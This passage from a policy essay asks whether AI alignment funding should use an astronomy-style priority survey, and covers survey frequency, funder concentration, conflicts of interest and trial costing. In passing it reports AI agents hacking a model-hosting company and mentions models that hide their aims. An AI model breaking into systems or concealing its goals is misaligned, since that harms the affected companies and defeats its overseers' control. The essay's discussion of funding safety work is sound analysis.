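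The flexibility also let Roman keep its first place while its cost more than doubled, and no survey committee compared the more expensive telescope with the projects it had originally beaten. A rank attached to a purpose can protect a project long after the reasons for ranking it first have weakened. An alignment committee could reduce this risk by publishing, next to each rank, the cost at which it would reconsider that rank.

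### Discoveries nobody planned

Astronomers have also benefited from telescopes whose most important uses they did not foresee. The radio astronomer Ray Norris went through *National Geographic*'s list of Hubble's ten greatest discoveries and found that only one had been a key project in the case for building the telescope. Individual astronomers had planned another four. The other five were unplanned, including Hubble's part in discovering that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which led to a Nobel Prize.

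A magazine's top ten is a rough measure and may favor surprising results. But if the count is even roughly right, a survey can be wrong about what astronomers will discover and still recommend the right telescope. Hubble could observe almost anything bright enough, and astronomers compete for time on it every year, so choosing how to use it takes much less time than choosing to build it did.

Alignment has few instruments as general as Hubble. The nearest equivalents are shared computing, secure access to the strongest models, and collections of models with deliberately planted flaws on which anyone can test a method. Researchers with very different agendas would use these resources, so a committee could rank them for several years at a time with less risk of the ranking becoming outdated. Computers still become obsolete, and researchers may learn little about a large model from a flaw planted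 in a small one. But these resources would probably stay useful longer than a judgment that one training method is better than another.

### Surveying more often

Repeating the survey every year would bring the average age of its evidence down to two and a half years if a committee still took two years to prepare each list, but each new committee would have to start before the previous one had finished. An expert poll is quicker. O'Brien and colleagues were consulting specialists on their list of research areas by late October 2024 and published about seven months later. If they kept the poll continuously up to date, as they hope to, and respondents each revised their ratings once a year, at times spread evenly through the year, the average rating would be six months old.

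Frequent polls make it harder to tell real changes from chance. Even with 32 ratings of each area, the standard error of a promise score would be about 1 point, as calculated earlier. If different people answer each year, the standard error of the change between two years is √2 times as large, or about 1.4 points. An area's score would have to change by nearly 3 points before a funder could be fairly confident that opinion had changed. First and ninth place were 3 points apart in the 2025 results.

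Organisers could reduce this problem by asking the same people each year, because someone who rates everything strictly will probably do so again. But people lose interest, and if a fifth of the panel dropped out every year, only about half of the original members would remain after three years. Their replacements would bring back some of the noise. New respondents are also valuable because they are more likely to know about new subjects.

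Faster lists also do not speed up money that funders have already committed. If each grant lasts G years, the evidence behind the spending is older still:

average age of the evidence behind current spending = P + L/2 + G/2

With six months of preparation, a yearly list and three-year grants, the average delay is two and a half years. A perfect poll, updated every day, would only reduce it to one and a half years. Funders could make shorter grants, but researchers would then spend more time applying for money and would avoid long projects. Grants cause the same delay for funders who choose their own priorities, so a common list is at a disadvantage only if P and L are larger for the committee than for those funders.

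A yearly ranking could also be unfair to slow work, as the 2025 survey's two-year limit was. An agenda that needs five years to produce its first result would go through five rankings before it had anything to show. But if dangerous systems arrive within three years, a five-year agenda may deserve a low rank.

AI's growing role in research makes tractability harder to judge. If models do much of the work, an agenda that once needed five years might need one, and mathematical agendas whose results a computer can check might gain the most. Experts who rated tractability in early 2025 were mostly thinking of what people could do with an extra $10 million. Their ratings could be out of date even where their view of the problem has not changed.

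### Ranking problems instead of methods

The evidence from the 2019 roadmap and Roman suggests that a committee should rank problems and let funders choose the methods. Astro2020's science panels did something similar when they chose their 24 questions without linking them to particular telescopes.

To find out whether a model is hiding its aims, researchers might inspect its internal computations, set traps for it during testing or train another model to question it. A ranking of these methods might not last a year, but a committee could rank the problem itself first in 2027 and still be right in 2030, even if two of the three methods had failed by then.

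However, a funder has to pay for methods. Ranking a problem at the top does not help a foundation choose between an interpretability team and a team that designs tests. If the committee defines its problems broadly enough, they will never go out of date, but they will not rule anything out. "Make AI trustworthy" would have been a sound priority in 2019 and would be one now. A useful entry has to be narrow enough that someone could later show it was solved or had stopped mattering.

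Problems change too. In a single year, the Singapore Consensus gave societal resilience its own chapter and dropped its entry on agent foundations from the main document. One way to handle this is to keep two lists and update them at different rates. A committee could spend a year ranking problems and use the result for three years, so the ranking's average age, counted from the start of work, would be two and a half years. Funders or a standing panel could review the methods for each problem every year, with three months of preparation, for an average age of nine months. Funders could use the slower list to decide which problems to fund and the faster one to help them choose among applicants.

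### Using software to follow the field

Software could shorten the preparation by processing more papers than a committee can read. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Science Prioritization for Astro2020* started from an estimate that the number of scientific papers published each year doubles about every eight or nine years, while the size of a survey committee hardly changes. It proposed leaving the decisions to people and warned against using the software for "ranking missions", because the software would be most useful for finding productive areas of research.

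Some of the same researchers later carried out a version of the trial they had suggested. Thomas, Thronson and colleagues (2022), in *Determining Research Priorities for Astronomy Using Machine Learning*, took about 85,000 abstracts that leading astronomy journals published between 1998 and 2010. Their software grouped scientific terms that tend to appear together into topics. For each topic they added up its share of every abstract, which they called its count, and worked out how fast the count was growing each year. They then combined the two:

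research interest = (annual growth rate + 0.1) × count

A topic with a count of 1,000 and no growth scores 100. A topic with a count of 200 that grows by 40 percent a year also scores 100, since (0.4 + 0.1) × 200 = 100. A topic that shrinks by 10 percent a year scores zero, whatever its count.

Finally, Thomas and colleagues measured how much space the science chapters of the 2010 survey gave to each topic. The correlation with research interest was about 0.6, so research interest accounts for roughly a third of the variation between topics. The white papers that astronomers had sent to the survey showed a similar correlation. But only a topic's growth rate was a good guide to how often other researchers cited its papers, with a correlation of about 0.7. The team concluded that the survey may put too much weight on established research and too little on new, fast-growing subjects.

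This is a useful warning, since a ten-year list is harmed most by missing a subject that is about to grow. But the evidence is indirect. Citations measure attention, and a popular subject can attract many papers without deserving a new telescope. The study also measured the amount of text on each topic in the survey. It did not test whether the software could have predicted which projects the survey would rank highest, or which would succeed.

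In alignment, a tool that rewarded fast-growing subjects could reinforce fashion, one of the faults a ranking is supposed to correct. It would also miss unpublished work inside AI companies. Funders could instead use the same counts to look for problems that experts rate as important but few people are publishing on. The counts would also supply the amount of existing work on each problem, one of the numbers Gekker and colleagues needed for their cost-effectiveness formula.

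Language models can now read whole papers, compare methods and look for results that contradict one another. Someone could test their judgment by giving a model only the research available in early 2025 and asking which areas experts would rate highest at the end of 2026. The model's training data would have to end before the period it was predicting, or the data might include the answer. The test should also use models from several developers, because each developer favors certain research agendas and its model's answers might reflect them.

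### The cost in researchers' time

Committees are slow and also take up a lot of people's time. Astro2020 had 147 committee and panel members. If each gave a tenth of their working time for two years, that comes to about 29 person-years. Astronomers also wrote almost 900 white papers, which would add about 36 person-years if each took one person two weeks. The total of about 65 person-years excludes the much larger effort of designing the telescopes.

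Astronomers put this much time into a survey once a decade. A field of 1,000 alignment researchers that did the same every year would spend 6.5 percent of its working time on the survey, and the ranking would have to make the rest of its work about 7 percent more valuable to break even. A survey every three years would take about 2 percent. That might be worthwhile if a few agendas are many times more useful than the others and the committee can identify them, but it would be a waste if the committee mostly confirmed what funders already believed.

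A poll takes far less work. The larger survey suggested earlier would need 960 ratings per round. At five minutes per rating, with three rounds to let people reconsider, respondents would spend 240 hours in total, or six weeks of one person's working time. The organisers would spend much longer, but a small team could run it without taking many senior researchers away from their own projects. Software could save more time by drafting the description of each area and collecting the latest results for respondents to check.

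A poll lacks the long discussion that Bahcall valued. A sensible compromise would be to poll the field every year and convene a committee only for the questions that polls handle worst, such as whether to fund an area that splits experts into two camps or a shared facility too expensive for one funder. Each committee could spend three months on one decision instead of two years on all of them.

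## Whether alignment funding is organised so that a ranking would count

Astronomers have to choose between telescopes because they can't usefully split the money among them. Half the price of Astro2020's 6-metre telescope would buy NASA some mirror segments and drawings, but not a working telescope. NASA can't afford two such telescopes at once either, so choosing one means refusing its rivals for a decade or more.

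Most alignment grants are far smaller and easier to stop. The UK government's Alignment Project typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability work in 2026, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. The AI Safety Fund split more than $5 million among 11 teams, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A funder can support dozens of such projects, end one after a year and give the money to another. Ranking two of them in the wrong order usually wastes a few months and less than a million dollars.

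Funders made much bigger grants in 2026, but they can divide these too. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring progress and computing needs. The grant did not crowd out other work as Webb did. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, although Redwood and Resolution may well compete for the same researchers.

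### Clusters, secure facilities and access to models

Some alignment work does need expensive equipment, as astronomy needs telescopes. OpenAI says that independent researchers often struggle to do work that requires the newest models and a lot of computing. A cluster that can train large models is expensive, and its chips have to work together, but researchers can share it by the hour, and a funder can rent one instead of building it. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Someone must decide which projects get that computing, but a panel could do so regularly without a survey, as with observing time on Hubble.

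Secure evaluation facilities are harder to fund in parts. To find out what an AI agent can break into, researchers have to give it real tools and a realistic network while keeping it contained. OpenAI's agents have already hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. A facility that isolates nine-tenths of its machines isn't safe, so nine-tenths of the security budget buys very little. Funders would probably want only a few such facilities, and a committee could usefully rank proposals for them.

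Funding alone doesn't give evaluators access to a company's unreleased models and internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on access that Anthropic granted, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. A company can host only a limited number of outside evaluators, so a ranking of what they should examine first would be useful. But companies would have to agree to follow it, because philanthropists can't grant the access themselves.

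A survey limited to facilities and access would be much smaller than Astro2020. Its ranking would probably affect more decisions than a ranking of every research agenda, because funders and companies do have to choose which facilities and access to provide.

### Who pays, and how much

The grant platform Manifund has compiled the fullest public estimates of what funders outside the AI companies give. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the totals are sums of the rows.

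| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
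| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total, though the 2026 share is less certain. Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is based partly on more than $130 million of grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. By November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants. Longview's figure comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. If the foundation gave only $130 million and Longview gave $100 million, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 61 percent.

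The table counts some money twice, because some of these funders give to one another. It also covers all of AI safety, including policy and training. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. None of these figures separates alignment from the rest.

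There are fewer donors than funds because some donors give to more than one. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also gave $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, to which Jaan Tallinn gave $34 million. Both men support Lightcone Commons.

Public programs with published figures are small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the Alignment Project's total as £27 million (roughly $36 million), about a fifth of which came from OpenAI. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and NSF run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

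AI companies' spending is harder to estimate. Anthropic calculated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's total computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, but much of that presumably went on serving customers. If between a quarter and three-quarters of it paid for research and development, and the July week was typical, safety work used between $130 million and $400 million of computing in six months, excluding salaries. The upper figure is close to half a year's expected giving by all the funders in the table except Coefficient.

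### Whose commission would matter

In astronomy, the agencies that pay for the survey also use it, and Rieke notes that they typically start work on its task and timing more than two years before they want the report. An alignment survey would need Coefficient among its sponsors to have a comparable effect. If a survey persuaded Coefficient to redirect a tenth of its expected 2026 giving, $100 million would move, compared with about $40 million if the ten smallest funders in the table each redirected a tenth of theirs.

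Coefficient also increasingly needs a view on priorities. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient has shifted towards finding people to fill gaps that had attracted no good applications, and that it closed a call for proposals to free staff for this work. A funder that sets out to create organisations, rather than choose among applications, must first decide which organisations are missing, and a survey could help with that.

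Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to be short of money the way NASA is. It says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are more promising projects than people to do them, though it still expects to turn down good proposals. A ranking helps less when researchers are scarcer than money, unless it persuades researchers to change subject. The Alignment Project's position is closer to NASA's. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

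One large sponsor would therefore be enough to move money, but might not be enough to make anyone follow the ranking. NASA has to defend its budget to the White House and Congress, which can ask why it departed from the survey. Coefficient answers mainly to its donors, and a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets Coefficient adopt a committee's advice quickly or ignore it just as easily. A promise to publish reasons for any large departure from the ranking would help, as would a second sponsor. The UK AI Security Institute would be a good choice because other governments and several companies already contribute to its fund.

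Two sponsors might also reach donors who haven't started giving. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has since listed, according to Chen. Only part of the added money would go to AI safety. Coefficient already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, and new donors without their own specialists may be the most likely to use a ranking.

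The same uncertainty makes it hard to give a committee a budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Money could also disappear. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years, and one respondent relayed Claude's estimate of 10 percent, adding that the true figure might be higher. Rieke thought that even the 2010 astronomy committee had spent too much effort matching projects to particular yearly budgets, and suggested checking the total for the decade instead. An alignment committee could recommend how to spend the next $100 million, and the $100 million after that, without predicting when either would arrive.

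### Choosing a convener

The National Academies have the most experience of ranking a divided field's competing proposals, and they have no alignment program of their own to protect. But federal agencies usually commission their studies, and those agencies appear to fund only a small part of alignment research. A private foundation could commission a study, but it might not wait for the result. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and Resolution's grant took six weeks. At its present rate, Coefficient would spend another $2 billion during a two-year study.

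The UK AI Security Institute has closer ties to funders and researchers. OpenAI praised its coalition of government, academic, philanthropic and industry partners and its large pool of reviewed proposals. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. But the institute is also a funder with its own research agenda, and a ranking would include methods that some of its partners favor. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence which projects the fund selects. Ranking whole agendas would test that independence more, because it might place OpenAI's main approach near the bottom.

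An international body could include Chinese companies and governments that would hesitate to follow an American committee. Staff from such companies attended the Singapore meetings only as individuals, and the organisers control none of the large budgets. An international body would need funders to commit to using its list before it started work. Otherwise, they could ignore it, as they can existing lists.

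Kraprayoon proposes an American consortium of government agencies, AI companies and universities that would support research on AI reliability and security through fast grants and prizes. It would bring funders and researchers together, but they would be too close to produce an independent ranking. Dividing the roles as astronomers do seems safer. Coefficient and the UK institute could pay for the ranking and negotiate its questions, while an academy chose the committee and had final control over the text. To keep up with the sponsors, the academy would have to answer narrower questions than Astro2020 did, in months instead of years.

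### Panel members with something to gain

The survey for the 2000s looked at members' personal financial interests but, Rieke writes, was less careful about their institutions' interests. Some astronomers later suspected that decisions had been made in "smoke-filled rooms". The 2010 survey looked closely at whether each candidate for membership was promoting a project. This ruled out many knowledgeable people, and Rieke judged that advocates had much less influence as a result.

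She also writes that financial conflicts rarely affect astronomy decisions. They could easily affect alignment decisions, because researchers at AI companies often own shares in their employer, and a high rank for its main safety method might reassure regulators and customers. Funders have started to address their own conflicts. Coefficient by default donates its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, and Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A committee could ask members to sell their shares in AI companies, though few current employees would agree. The 2010 survey's members included a retired Lockheed Martin executive, and the nearest equivalent might be former AI company staff who had sold their shares.

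Members from outside the companies would often depend on the funders they were advising. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, named the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI also belongs to a panel of outside organisations that the fund's managers consult on disputed grants. The panel's opinions are not binding and members can abstain, but the applicants they comment on may be their competitors.

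Many astronomers also depend on grants, from NASA and NSF, and the Academies don't exclude them for it. But individual grantmakers have more power in alignment. An astronomer who criticises a NASA mission will usually have the next grant application judged by a panel of peers, while an alignment researcher who gives a low rank to a Coefficient grantmaker's favorite agenda may need that grantmaker's support a few months later. Resolution's staff would be in an especially awkward position, because Coefficient is their only funder so far.

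Excluding everyone connected to a company or funder would leave very few specialists. A better rule would let company researchers and current grantees submit evidence and answer questions, but bar them from the final ranking of their own agendas and the closest competing ones. Voting members could come from neighbouring fields such as computer security, statistics and economics. Anonymous votes would protect those who depend on a sponsor.

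The committee would still need to see what companies know. METR negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. The committee should insist on the same terms, because otherwise a company could improve its agenda's rank by showing only its successes.

### Costing work that nobody knows how to finish

Astronomers can estimate what a telescope will cost because everyone knows what a finished telescope is, though the estimates can still be badly wrong. Rieke shows that the giant ground telescope ranked first in the survey for the 2000s was priced at $300 million at the time and at $700 million to $1 billion ten years later. Unlike with a telescope, nobody can say what finished interpretability research would consist of, let alone how many people it would take, so a total cost for the agenda would be a guess.

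Supporters of a ranking can reply that funders can fund a two-year attempt at a defined milestone rather than the whole agenda, and that a team can estimate the cost of salaries and computing for that attempt. Coefficient's Project Tailwind already divides support for new organisations into stages of $200,000 to $2 million, $2 million to $20 million, and $20 million to more than $200 million. The UK institute worked with its 101 shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets before experts reviewed them. If the institute recorded what the 60 funded projects eventually spent, an independent evaluator would have the start of a cost record like the one contractors use for spacecraft.

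However, a staged budget doesn't necessarily test the research. The last $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on hiring and computing needs, which measure the team's growth, and not directly on whether its ideas work.

A small trial can test the ideas, and its value depends on how well it separates good agendas from bad. Suppose an agenda has a 20 percent chance of working and costs $20 million to pursue in full. A funder who backs many such agendas without testing them pays $100 million for each success. Now suppose a $2 million trial passes 80 percent of the agendas that would work and 20 percent of those that wouldn't:

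share that pass = (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32

average cost per agenda = 2 + (0.32 × 20) = $8.4 million

Sixteen percent of the agendas both pass the trial and work, so each success costs $52.5 million, just over half as much as before. If the trial were no better than a coin toss, each success would cost $120 million, and the funder would do better to skip the trial.

An evaluator could estimate the trial's cost fairly accurately, but specialists would have to judge how much it would reveal, and those who expect future models to be deceptive would often disagree with the others. Where they disagree, a committee could state the cost of the next two years of work and the question that work should answer, and give no cost for later work.
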